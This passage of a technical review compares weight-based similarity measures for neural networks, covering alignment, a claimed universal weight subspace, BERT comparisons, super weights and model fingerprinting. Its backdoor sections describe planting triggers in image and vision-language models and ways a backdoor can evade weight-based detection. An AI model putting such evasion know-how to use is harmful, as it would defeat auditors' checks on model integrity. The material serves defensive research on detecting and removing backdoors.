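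Fitting a rotation also requires enough data. Truong and Phan aligned the 512-wide final hidden layers of five MNIST networks, using between 100 and 5,000 images. With 100 images, the activations determine the rotation in at most 100 of the 512 directions. Truong and Phan used 1,000 or 5,000 images for their main results and treated the smaller samples as stress tests.

In one experiment, alignment didn't make separately trained networks interchangeable. Researchers moved each network's output layer into the coordinates of each other network and recorded its average outputs for every digit. After subtracting what the compared networks had in common, they identified the source network correctly for all 20 ordered pairs. With five networks, the probability of doing this by chance was 0.0083. This happened even though the networks had reached neural collapse, a late stage of training in which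 separately trained classifiers approach the same simple geometry.

#### What the weight covariances contain

In one type of network, the covariances contain nearly everything that affects performance. Guth and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train scattering networks, which have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine channels. They then drew random weights with the learned covariances. If the layers were wide enough, the resulting networks classified images about as accurately as the trained ones. Training these networks changed the covariances but nearly preserved the random part of each neuron's weights. Guth and colleagues think a model based on covariances alone is too restrictive to describe all trained networks.

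If a network follows the model, DOCS and other measures that match individual neurons would partly compare what remains of the random initialization. Weight matching can still succeed because the covariances in trained networks are approximately low-rank, so the weight vectors lie mostly in a few dimensions. A wide layer fills that space densely enough for many neurons to have a close counterpart in another network, which would also help explain why matching works best in wide networks.

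Guth and colleagues also found that the main eigenvectors of the weight covariance are close to those of the input covariance. The weights of these image networks therefore partly reflect the input statistics that weight-only measures leave out. This would not be enough to reproduce activation CKA, which also depends on how much the inputs vary along each direction.

### The universal weight subspace claim

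Kaushik and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no rotation is necessary. They argue that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional weight subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data. They describe their work as extending earlier findings in image networks, including Guth and Ménard's 2024 finding that some eigenvectors recur across convolutional networks trained on different datasets.

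For each layer, their algorithm has five steps:

1. Stack the weight arrays of all the models.
2. Subtract an average.
3. Pool the rows of all the matrices, or the columns, and find their principal components.
4. Keep the smallest number of components that explains a chosen share of the variance.
5. Rebuild each model's weights as the average plus the part that lies in the kept components.

Some experiments compress only the rows or only the columns, and others compress both. They then test whether the rebuilt model still works. This test is most informative when the rebuilt model was not used to find the components.

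The algorithm assumes aligned weights, but Kaushik and colleagues describe only matching the arrays' shapes, not aligning the neurons. For rows, the components depend on the sum of the models' $W^{\top}W$ matrices (after centering), so the order of each layer's own neurons has no effect. The order of its inputs does matter, because the same learned direction appears as two different directions if two networks order those inputs differently.

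#### Collections with common starting weights

The largest collections consist partly or entirely of fine-tuned models. Kaushik and colleagues downloaded about 500 vision transformers (ViTs) without filtering them and kept a 16-dimensional subspace in each layer except the first and last.

| Models rebuilt | Original accuracy | Accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|
| ViTs from the collection | 94.4% | 94.1% |
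| Five other ViTs | 91.3% | 87.8% |

The paper describes the models' initializations as varied. But many of the listed names begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a popular pretrained model from Google. The name also describes an architecture, so it doesn't prove that the models share starting weights, but most people use such a model by fine-tuning it. The paper describes both the 50 Llama 3 8B models and the 177 GPT-2 models as fine-tuned.

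Shared starting weights could explain the accuracy after projection even if no universal subspace exists. When the algorithm compresses both rows and columns, it subtracts the entrywise mean of the models' weights. For models fine-tuned from the same starting point, this mean will be close to the pretrained weights, so the 16 directions only have to describe the fine-tuning updates.

The high accuracy suggests that something like this happened. If the subtracted average were only a single row or column, each rebuilt matrix would have a rank of at most 17. ViT-Base is 768 wide, and the pretrained transformers examined in *VeFA* needed about two-thirds of their singular directions to hold 99% of the energy. A ViT with rank-17 matrices would probably not keep 94% accuracy. A simple control would replace each model's weights with the mean alone, without any components. If accuracy stayed high,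 the subspace would explain little of it.

#### 500 LoRA updates

The 500 LoRA updates share the same starting weights because each one adapts the same Mistral 7B model to a different language task. Kaushik and colleagues pooled the vectors in the narrow LoRA matrices and found that 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in every layer. They then rebuilt the updates for nine held-out tasks from subspaces based on different numbers of other updates, and scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

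| Updates used to find the subspace | Rouge-L on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original updates, no projection | 73.7 |

This is reasonable evidence that many fine-tuning tasks use overlapping directions, though LoRA's random starting rows could account for part of the overlap. These updates have rank 16, so if the 500 runs used the same seed, the starting rows alone would provide about 16 shared directions. They can't explain the whole result, because a few updates would then have been enough to find the subspace, but the scores rose steadily up to 250 updates.

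Kaushik and colleagues also replaced the main components with the next ones in order, and performance fell sharply. This shows that the main components matter, but it doesn't explain why the models share them. They acknowledge that their analysis describes the narrow matrices as stored, not the full updates $BA$.

#### Nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch

The best answer to the objection about starting weights is an experiment on nine ResNet-50 image networks, each trained from its own random start. Their datasets included faces, medical scans, house numbers, animal and plant species, and everyday objects. For each of five networks, Kaushik and colleagues computed the components from only the other eight, rebuilt the network, and measured its accuracy without further training. The original networks averaged 81.00%.

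| Variance kept | Accuracy, network included | Accuracy, network held out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.45% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

The main text highlights the 77.91% in the third row. Holding a network out makes almost no difference in that row, so the shared components also fit networks that weren't used to choose them.

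These components are much more limited than the phrase "weight subspace" suggests. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every pair of input and output channels, and Kaushik and colleagues treated each kernel as a separate data point. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, so the subspace for such a layer has at most nine dimensions, even if the layer has hundreds of channels.

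They give the variance threshold instead of the rank, but we can estimate the rank from another experiment, in which they retrained only the coefficients of the components. A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels. There were 2.10 million coefficients at the 80% threshold, or about 1.7 per kernel, and 1.28 million at 60%, or almost exactly one per kernel. The 77.91% result therefore seems to use an average of between one and two of the nine possible spatial patterns per kernel.

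About two-thirds of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, containing roughly half of the convolutional weights, have 1×1 kernels. Each 1×1 kernel is a single number, so the projection has nothing to remove from these layers.

The experiment therefore shows that separately trained image networks use similar spatial patterns in their filters. These patterns can be compared without aligning the networks, because the top-left corner of a kernel is the same spatial position in every network. But the coefficients, which determine how strongly each channel affects each other channel, come from the network being rebuilt. The result doesn't show that the networks share directions among their channels, which a comparison of learned representations would need.

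The same applies to 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, some of them fine-tuned. Kaushik and colleagues also treated these generators' kernels as spatial vectors, and the rebuilt generators kept nearly the same average image-quality score.

#### What a control with reordered neurons would show

Randomly reordering the channels of each ResNet-50, with matching changes in the next layer, would not change the function the network computes. It would also leave the pooled set of kernels unchanged, so every number in the table would stay the same. The experiment therefore can't provide evidence that the channels are aligned.

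The same control would be informative for the transformers, because training from another random start could just as easily have produced the reordered copy as the original. If the subspace doesn't depend on initialization, reordering shouldn't change it.

A symmetry argument suggests that a large collection of separately trained networks can't share a low-dimensional subspace of hidden coordinates, apart from a single direction, unless someone aligns the networks first. Standard random initialization treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so across many independent training runs, every ordering of those neurons is equally likely. The average of $W^{\top}W$ over all orderings of the inputs has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Such a matrix scales all vectors perpendicular to the direction with equal coordinates by the same factor, so only that direction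 can stand out.

Kaushik and colleagues prove that two separately trained networks will have similar weight subspaces under certain conditions, but reordering hidden neurons violates one of them. They assume that if the two networks' subspaces are close in one layer, the input covariances of the next layer are close too. Suppose one network is a copy of the other with the neurons in its first hidden layer reordered. Their first-layer row spaces are identical, so the assumption requires their second-layer input covariances to be identical. But if the original network's covariance is $S$, the copy's is $PSP^{\top}$, where $P$ is the permutation matrix for the reordering, and this generally differs from $S$. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold for every architecture or training method.

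They also tested 20 networks that generate 3D shapes, each trained from scratch on a different shape. This is a closer test of the claim because these networks' layers have ordinary weight matrices. Keeping 95% of the variance raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. By the symmetry argument, keeping that much variance should require most of the directions, so the number of directions kept would be more informative than the 95% threshold.

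Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work. They also warn that nine ResNet-50s are too few for a good estimate. They normally prefer layers that score at least 0.2 on their measure of suitability, and this collection scored 0.0183. The measure combines the number of models with signs of how well trained they are, but it doesn't check whether their subspaces align.

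### BERT models of different languages

In *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023) used a weight-only measure to compare BERT models, each trained by other developers on a single language. They tested whether languages with similar grammar have models with similar weights.

Their measure, bidimensional CKA (biCKA), takes both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix into account. It places $W$ and $W^{\top}$ in opposite corners of a larger matrix, fills the rest with zeros, and applies linear CKA to the result. Leaving out the subtraction of means, the formula simplifies to

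$$\mathrm{biCKA}(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}+\frac{\|AB^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|AA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BB^{\top}\|_F}\right).$$

The second term of biCKA is the weight score, and the first is the same score for the transposed matrices. Reordering a layer's neurons changes the first term, and reordering its inputs changes the second. The approximation for CKA's chance level gives about 0.5 for biCKA with matrices of any shape, because a long matrix with a chance level of 0.2 on one term has a chance level of 0.8 on the other.

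Ruzzetti and colleagues measured how similar two languages are using the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical features. They chose 12 features of word structure and 18 of syntax, such as whether the verb comes before the object, and two linguists filled in missing values. They then calculated the rank correlation between biCKA and language similarity across pairs of languages, separately for each type of weight matrix in each of BERT's 12 layers.

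BERT models of languages with more similar syntax tended to have more similar weights in the middle layers, where earlier research had located most of BERT's knowledge of syntax. The weights also became more similar after further training on translations of the same texts. Ruzzetti and colleagues cite a study by Vulić and colleagues in which CKA between the activations for translated words was also higher for more similar languages. Weight similarity and activation similarity may therefore both increase with language similarity, although the two studies didn't compare the same matrices and activations.

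It is puzzling that biCKA works here at all, because separately trained BERT models should have different axes and neuron orders. The singular values may be responsible. If $A$ is an $m\times m$ matrix, let

$$r_A=\frac{\big(\operatorname{tr}A^{\top}A\big)^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F^2}$$

be its effective number of singular directions. If $B$ is another matrix of the same size whose axes have a random orientation relative to $A$'s, the expected biCKA is about $\sqrt{r_Ar_B}/m$. For the 768-wide attention matrices in BERT, two models with $r=384$ would score about 0.50, and two with $r=300$ about 0.39, whatever directions they had learned.

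biCKA could be higher for models whose singular values are more evenly spread, and that spread may depend on the amount of training data, the length of training and the developer's settings. Models for languages in the same family could also share settings. For example, one developer, Schweter, released both the Italian and the French model. The effect is in the middle layers, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but each model has 72 weight matrices of the types compared, so some correlations would be high by chance.

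Randomly reordering each BERT model's neurons and residual coordinates would help here too. If the correlation with syntax survived, biCKA would be detecting properties that don't depend on learned directions, such as singular values. If it disappeared, the models must have shared some coordinates, perhaps because their developers started from the same pretrained weights.

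## Experiments in which the change to the model is known

Researchers who compare existing networks rarely know how the networks differ, so they can't tell whether a surprising score reflects the networks or a flaw in the measure. They can avoid this problem by deliberately changing a model and checking which measures detect the change. A good experiment also includes a harmless change of similar size that should not affect the score.

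### Adding and removing a digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity, their data-free score for networks built from multiplications, in four experiments. In one, they trained a small network with a single bilinear layer to read photographed house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The network began with the digits 0 to 4, and each later stage added one digit until it had all ten. In three more stages, it continued training on all ten digits, then trained without the 9s, and then with them again. The first of these three stages, in which the data didn't change, is a control, because restarting training with a high learning rate could alter the weights by itself.

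Tensor similarity clearly separated checkpoints (saved copies of the network) made during stages with 9s from those made during stages without them. The cosine between raw weights and the CKA between outputs gave much weaker signals. Tensor similarity separated the two groups most clearly on the slice of the tensor that produces the network's score for the digit 9. On this slice, the network that had forgotten 9s resembled the networks that had never trained on them, and both were nearly orthogonal to the networks that could recognize 9s.

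Part of that sharpness comes from knowing which output to examine. When restricted to the weights for digit 9, the raw cosine was still much weaker than tensor similarity, but there is no CKA score for that output alone.

As a further check, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained another network from a different random seed and on different images, first without 9s and then with them. They subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one to isolate what learning 9s had changed. The original network's similarity to this difference fell when that network stopped training on 9s and recovered when it resumed. The two networks needed no alignment because the tensor doesn't depend on the order of hidden neurons, and both networks have the same pixels as inputs and the same digits as outputs.

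### Grokking in modular addition

Some networks memorize their training examples long before they learn a rule that works on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Earlier research had shown that networks solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the experimenters knew what the final solution should look like.

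The network reached perfect accuracy on the training examples almost immediately, and its accuracy on new examples later jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed three periods, corresponding to the random start, memorization and the final solution, and showed that the network kept changing after the jump in accuracy. The frequencies confirmed this, settling only near the end of training.

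This experiment didn't test any other measure, so it doesn't show that the raw cosine would have missed these changes. Comparing outputs would also have been easy, because the task has only 12,769 possible inputs. Tensor similarity gives weight to many inputs that can't occur. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 marking the value. Of the 25,651 products of two entries, 12,656 combine entries for two different values of the same number, such as a first number that is both 3 and 5. These products are always 0, but their coefficients still count towards the score.

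### A planted backdoor

For the backdoor experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the SVHN training images and labeled them all as 9. The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as 9. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor training. The separation in the table is the average similarity within these two groups minus the average similarity between them. For example, if pairs of checkpoints from the same group averaged 0.90 and pairs from different groups averaged 0.66, the separation would be 0.24.

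| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only on images that contained the trigger, which a tester would not normally have. A data-free measure can do better than a comparison on clean images. For example, if a network computes $x_1x_2$ and a backdoor changes this to $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ are pixels that are 0 in every clean image, the outputs on clean images are identical. Tensor similarity averages over random inputs in which all four pixels vary, so it drops to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

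The same example shows how a backdoor could escape detection. If the added term is $0.1x_3x_4$, tensor similarity is 0.995, but a trigger that sets both pixels to 10 adds 10 to the output, which is much larger than a typical value of $x_1x_2$. The limited range of image pixels makes such a backdoor harder to exploit, but hidden activations in language models can be thousands of times their usual size.

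The gap between 0.24 and 0.15 is modest, and the scores have different scales. It's also hard to judge whether a separation is large, because Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report one for the same amount of further training on clean images. More fundamentally, a person who downloads a model usually has no checkpoint from before the backdoor to compare it with.

### Checkpoints of a small language model

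The largest experiment used a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints and compared them by tensor similarity, the raw cosine, activations, outputs on real text, and outputs on random Gaussian inputs. They report that existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity divided training into several periods with sharp boundaries.

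Here the experimenters didn't know in advance what had changed. As a rough guide, they used the model's ability to complete common short sequences of tokens. This ability kept changing through most of training, which supports the claim that the later checkpoints differ but doesn't confirm where the boundaries should be. As with the DOCS heatmaps, a sharper pattern isn't necessarily more accurate.

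The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible for a multilayer attention model, though the model tested is far smaller than any language model in practical use and doesn't use standard attention.

### Do random inputs predict behavior on real ones?

Tensor similarity matches the agreement between two networks' outputs only for Gaussian inputs, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested it on nine input distributions. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, with five random seeds and 14 checkpoints per seed. For each distribution, they calculated the correlation between tensor similarity and the cosine between the networks' outputs.

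The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs. This is some of the most direct evidence that a score computed from weights can predict similarity on data. But the networks had only four inputs, and for six of the distributions their accuracy never rose much above 50%. Many of the pairs also combined an early checkpoint with a late one, which any reasonable measure should distinguish.

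The exception had a correlation of 0.61. In that distribution the fourth number was always −10, so it was almost never the answer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that many of the weights had no effect on the result as a result of this. Another likely reason is that tensor similarity treats the fourth input as having a typical size of 1, when its size is actually 10, so the score greatly understates how much small weights on that input affect the output.

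### Finding backdoor directions in vision-language models

Principal angles can be computed for ordinary networks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, used them to remove backdoors from models that describe images and answer questions about them. Their main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They fine-tuned only the adapter, which passes image information to the language model, on 3,000 examples. In most cases, 10% of these contained a trigger, such as a noisy patch or a faint overlay, and the answer "you have been hacked lol".

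They first compared each backdoored update with the update from clean fine-tuning. In LLaVA, most of the angles between the two top-five input subspaces were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70 degrees for each of six kinds of attack. The singular values of the clean and backdoored updates were nearly identical, so two-sided Procrustes, which compares only singular values, would have missed the backdoor.

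A defender normally has no clean version of the fine-tuned model, so the method, OrthoPurify, creates a rough substitute:

1. Fine-tune the original pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples.
2. For each weight matrix, find the top 10 input directions of this short update and of the suspicious model's update.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two subspaces, and select the suspicious model's directions with angles above 50 degrees.
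4. Remove the part of the suspicious update that reads from those directions.

Eight steps seem too few to imitate a full fine-tuning run, but the method only needs the run's main directions. Let $\mu$ be the average gradient over clean data, with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, and let $E$ be the error in estimating it from the first $T$ steps. If $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of that error, the largest angle $\theta$ between the true and estimated top-$k$ subspaces satisfies

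$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a few steps are enough if the gap between the singular values is wide. After two steps, the selected directions had a cosine above 0.97 with those found using a properly trained clean model.

#### Results and controls

Before OrthoPurify was applied, the attacks succeeded on 82–100% of images with the trigger. OrthoPurify reduced the success rate to 0% for all six attacks, on both models and in both captioning and question answering. Performance on clean images usually stayed about the same or improved, but in one case the question-answering score fell from 70 to 61.

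Yang and colleagues also tested whether removing any small set of directions would have worked. For each attack on LLaVA's captioning, they removed the same number of directions, chosen in three ways: those with the largest angles, random ones from the top 10, and those that best matched the clean update. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Attack | No removal | Large angles removed | Random removed (average) | Best-matching removed |
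|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99% | 0% | 71% | 84% |
| Blended | 98% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| WaNet | 99% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 98% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| VLOOD | 82% | 0% | 43% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the angles identify the right directions. Removing the best-matching directions also stopped two of the attacks, but it damaged the captions. An update made only of the directions with large angles rarely triggered the target phrase, so those directions don't contain the whole backdoor.

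These experiments also show that the cosine between updates is insensitive to a backdoor. The removed directions held between 3% and 15% of the update's squared norm. Removing a fraction $\rho$ of the squared norm gives a cosine of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ between the original and edited updates. For BadNet, $\rho$ was 0.034, so the cosine is 0.98, even though the trigger works 99% of the time in the original model and never in the edited one.

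#### Large angles without a backdoor

OrthoPurify is a method for removing backdoors, but its angles don't reliably show whether a model has one. When Yang and colleagues applied it to four models fine-tuned without a backdoor, it found directions above the threshold in all of them. Removing these directions slightly improved three models' scores and lowered the fourth's from 71 to 67.

Such false alarms are expected. Altaf found overlaps between updates from the same kind of data that would correspond to angles of about 44 to 59 degrees if all the angles in a comparison were equal. These overlaps were between output directions in a different kind of model, but they show that ordinary training runs can easily differ by 50 degrees.

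An attacker who knows about the method can also keep the angles small. Yang and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for moving outside the clean subspace. With a moderate penalty, the attack succeeded 94–99% of the time, and OrthoPurify at its usual threshold reduced this to 91–96%. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees stopped every attack, with little loss of caption quality. A stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor even without OrthoPurify. So in these tests a working backdoor needed some unusual directions, but the angles could be well within the range of ordinary training.

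The approach also works beyond adapters. On a version of LLaVA with all 7 billion parameters fine-tuned, it reduced the BadNet attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. It requires the pretrained weights and a few clean examples, but not the trigger.

### When removing one weight ruins a model

A tiny change to the weights can also have an obvious effect on the model's behavior across tasks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven tasks and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts each token.

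| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. The super weight is important because of its input, an unusually large activation from one hidden neuron in an early feed-forward layer. Multiplying the two produces a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream, which later layers carry forward unchanged. Removing the weight shrinks this value by 75%, and the model starts to favor words like "the". Restoring the value without the weight raises average accuracy to only about 50%, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

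#### How far the weight scores move

Setting some entries of a matrix $W$ to zero gives a cosine between the old and new matrices of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum w^2}{\|W\|_F^2}},$$

where the sum covers the removed weights. Yu and colleagues give the positions of super weights but not their values. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, provide enough figures for a rough estimate for OLMo-1B, where zeroing two weights in one matrix raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951.

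That matrix has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The weights classified as super weights average 0.206 in size, about 58 times their neighbors, so the neighbors are about 0.0035. If every weight in the matrix were that size, $\|W\|_F^2$ would be a little over 200, and removing two weights of 0.206 would give a cosine of 0.9998. Even if both were as large as the model's largest weight, 0.83, the cosine would be 0.997. Real weights vary in size, which makes the norm larger and the cosine closer to 1. An instruction-tuning update 10% as large as the weights would lower the cosine further, to about 0.995, without ruining the model.

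Subspace overlap would probably change little too, but individual angles might change much more. A random matrix of this shape with such small entries has a largest singular value of about 0.5 or 0.6. A weight of 0.83 could therefore form its own singular direction, and removing it would replace that direction with another. The overlap between the top 100 directions would still be about 0.99, but the largest angle could be close to 90 degrees. A weight of 0.206 would be too small to have this effect. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) links tokens with unusually large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the layers involved, which is some evidence that leading directions matter here.

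#### The same change in the weights without the damage

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models. In five, they removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified from unusually large activations, and all five models broke down. Removing the two largest weights in the same type of matrix had no effect on the other five. The table shows two models from each group.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
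|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 identified from activations | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 identified from activations | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 |

They conclude that not all language models collapse when super weights are removed. This doesn't follow from the experiment, because the two groups differed in how the weights were chosen as well as in the models. Super weights were never defined by large size, and a search based on activations might have found some in the second group.

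For weight-only measures, the harmless removals matter as much as the harmful ones. Removing Qwen2.5's largest weights had no effect, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. A cosine can't distinguish harmless removals from harmful ones because it depends only on the size of the removed weights relative to the whole matrix. Multiplying the weights by the square root of the input covariance (described earlier) should help because it enlarges weights whose inputs vary a lot.

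Small changes to such weights can also be harmful. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of OLMo-1B's super weights on a set of science questions, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this control only once. Direct training changed the super weights by about 8% on average, so the cosine similarity between the trained and original models' weights would still round to 1.00.

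This fragility may be less common in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) found large activations in every such model tested, but removing the corresponding weights stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Qwen3-MoE's three crucial weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as essential.

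### Which changes each measure can miss

No measure in these experiments detected every important change without also responding to some harmless ones. The table combines the experimental results with the symmetries and worked examples from earlier sections.

| Measure | Important changes it can miss | Harmless changes it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary data | behavior that only unusual inputs trigger | differences too small to affect any decision |
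| Cosine between weights | loss of one crucial weight or a few directions | reordered neurons |
| Mean subspace overlap | one new direction among many, or an update with its sign reversed | a rotated residual stream |
| Largest principal angle | a backdoor trained to stay close to the clean subspace | ordinary variation between training runs |
| Two-sided Procrustes | any change that preserves the singular values | rescaled neurons |
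| Tensor similarity | small weights that multiply very large inputs | changes that affect only impossible inputs |

Tensor similarity might do better with super weights than the last row suggests. In a deep network, earlier weights produce the large input that makes a super weight important, and the layer-by-layer calculation includes those weights. Nobody can test this on Llama, because its layers aren't polynomials.

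Activation CKA might also miss the loss of a super weight, even though the damage is obvious in the model's text. The huge activation usually occurs at the first token. A 75% reduction could still leave that token far from all the others, and a single extreme point can dominate linear CKA. The score would then stay close to 1 because the same token is extreme in both models, whatever happened at the other tokens. Yu and colleagues didn't measure CKA, but computing it on Llama-7B with and without the super weight, both including and excluding the first token, would test this.

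## Using weight similarity to trace which model came from which

Some developers have fine-tuned another group's released language model and then claimed to have trained their own from scratch. To check such a claim, researchers often use weight-only measures to decide whether one model was derived from the other, and they call the resulting scores fingerprints. Most developers say which model they started from, so researchers can test these measures on released models whose origins are known.

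### What each fingerprint compares

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, observed that further training barely changes the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long vector, once pretraining has converged. Weight symmetries can change this direction, however, so HuRef compares products of weight matrices that stay the same. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, for example, removes the freedom inside an attention head. A rotation $Q$ of the residual stream still changes this product, but it also rotates the token embeddings. If the rows of $E$ are the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens, then

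$$(EQ^{\top})(QW_Q^{\top}W_KQ^{\top})(QE^{\top})=EW_Q^{\top}W_KE^{\top}.$$

A related method from Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Ghost in the Transformer*, keeps only the singular values of such products.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, a later method with the same lead author, align the two models explicitly:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain. For each coordinate of the residual stream, list its value in every shared token's embedding.
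2. Pair the coordinates of one model with those of the other so that the total absolute cosine between the lists is as large as possible. Flip the sign of any pair with a negative cosine.
3. Apply this pairing to the query and key matrices, and compute the debiased CKA between matching matrices, with the stream coordinates as rows.
4. Average the absolute scores over all layers. If the models differ in depth, pair their layers first by solving another assignment problem.

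The result is the weight score from earlier sections, except for the debiasing and the subtraction of means. Zeng and colleagues found that debiasing greatly increased how far fine-tuned models scored above unrelated ones. Measured in standard deviations of the unrelated models' scores, the gap was 356 with debiased linear CKA and 18 with ordinary linear CKA, whose chance level for square matrices is about 0.5.

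The other fingerprints discard directions. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculate the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, then compare how these values change with depth in the two models.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, propose a "spectral" score called Trace. For each of seven types of matrix, they take the square root of the sum of squared singular values in every layer and correlate the two models' sequences of values. They then average the seven correlations. This square root is the Frobenius norm, which is proportional to the standard deviation of a matrix's entries if they average about zero. For attention matrices, Trace therefore uses nearly the same information as the method of Yoon and colleagues. Any advantage over that method probably comes from including the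 feed-forward matrices or from how Trace processes the sequences.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, look at how evenly the singular values are spread in the gate matrix of each feed-forward layer. They scale the top 128 singular values to sum to 1 and calculate

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\Big),$$

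which is 128 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if one dominates. Averaging $f$ over eight segments of the network's depth reduces the whole model to eight numbers. The similarity between two models is the squared correlation between their lists.

Like two-sided Procrustes, these last three methods need no alignment but can't detect whether two models use the same directions.

### Telling relatives from strangers

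Chen and colleagues applied four of the methods to the same models. Their 57 pairs consist of 20 that share a pretrained base, 27 from different developers, and 10 from the same series but of different sizes. (They describe their experiments as covering over 110 pairs, which includes a copy of each pair with slight noise added to the weights.)

| Method | Shared base | Different developers | Same series, different sizes |
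|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.67 |
| HuRef | 0.996 to 1.000 | −0.10 to 0.38 | not applicable |
| Layer statistics (Yoon) | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Trace | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.93 |

Every method separates the first group from the other two. The margin is narrow for layer statistics, because unrelated transformers often have similar profiles across depth. For example, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B score 0.96.

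Llama 2 7B and 13B are in the same series but have different widths and no common pretrained weights, so a low AWM score is correct if the question is whether one inherited weights from the other. Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider it a weakness that AWM can't distinguish models of the same series from unrelated ones. The 0.67 in the AWM row is for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and no other pair in that column exceeds 0.09. Zeng and colleagues classify Mixtral as a descendant of Mistral 7B, made by "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. AWM therefore seems to have detected inherited weights in a pair that was meant to be related only by series.

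Some of the figures for this comparison also look wrong. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the more closely related group scores higher than one from the other group. For separating same-series pairs from unrelated pairs, Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.256 for AWM and 0.850 for Trace, but the individual scores they list give about 0.72 and 0.96. They also say that Trace is stable under noise, but the listed score for Gemma 2B and 7B drops from 0.62 to 0.03 after noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001, which could hardly affect the norms of ordinary weight matrices.

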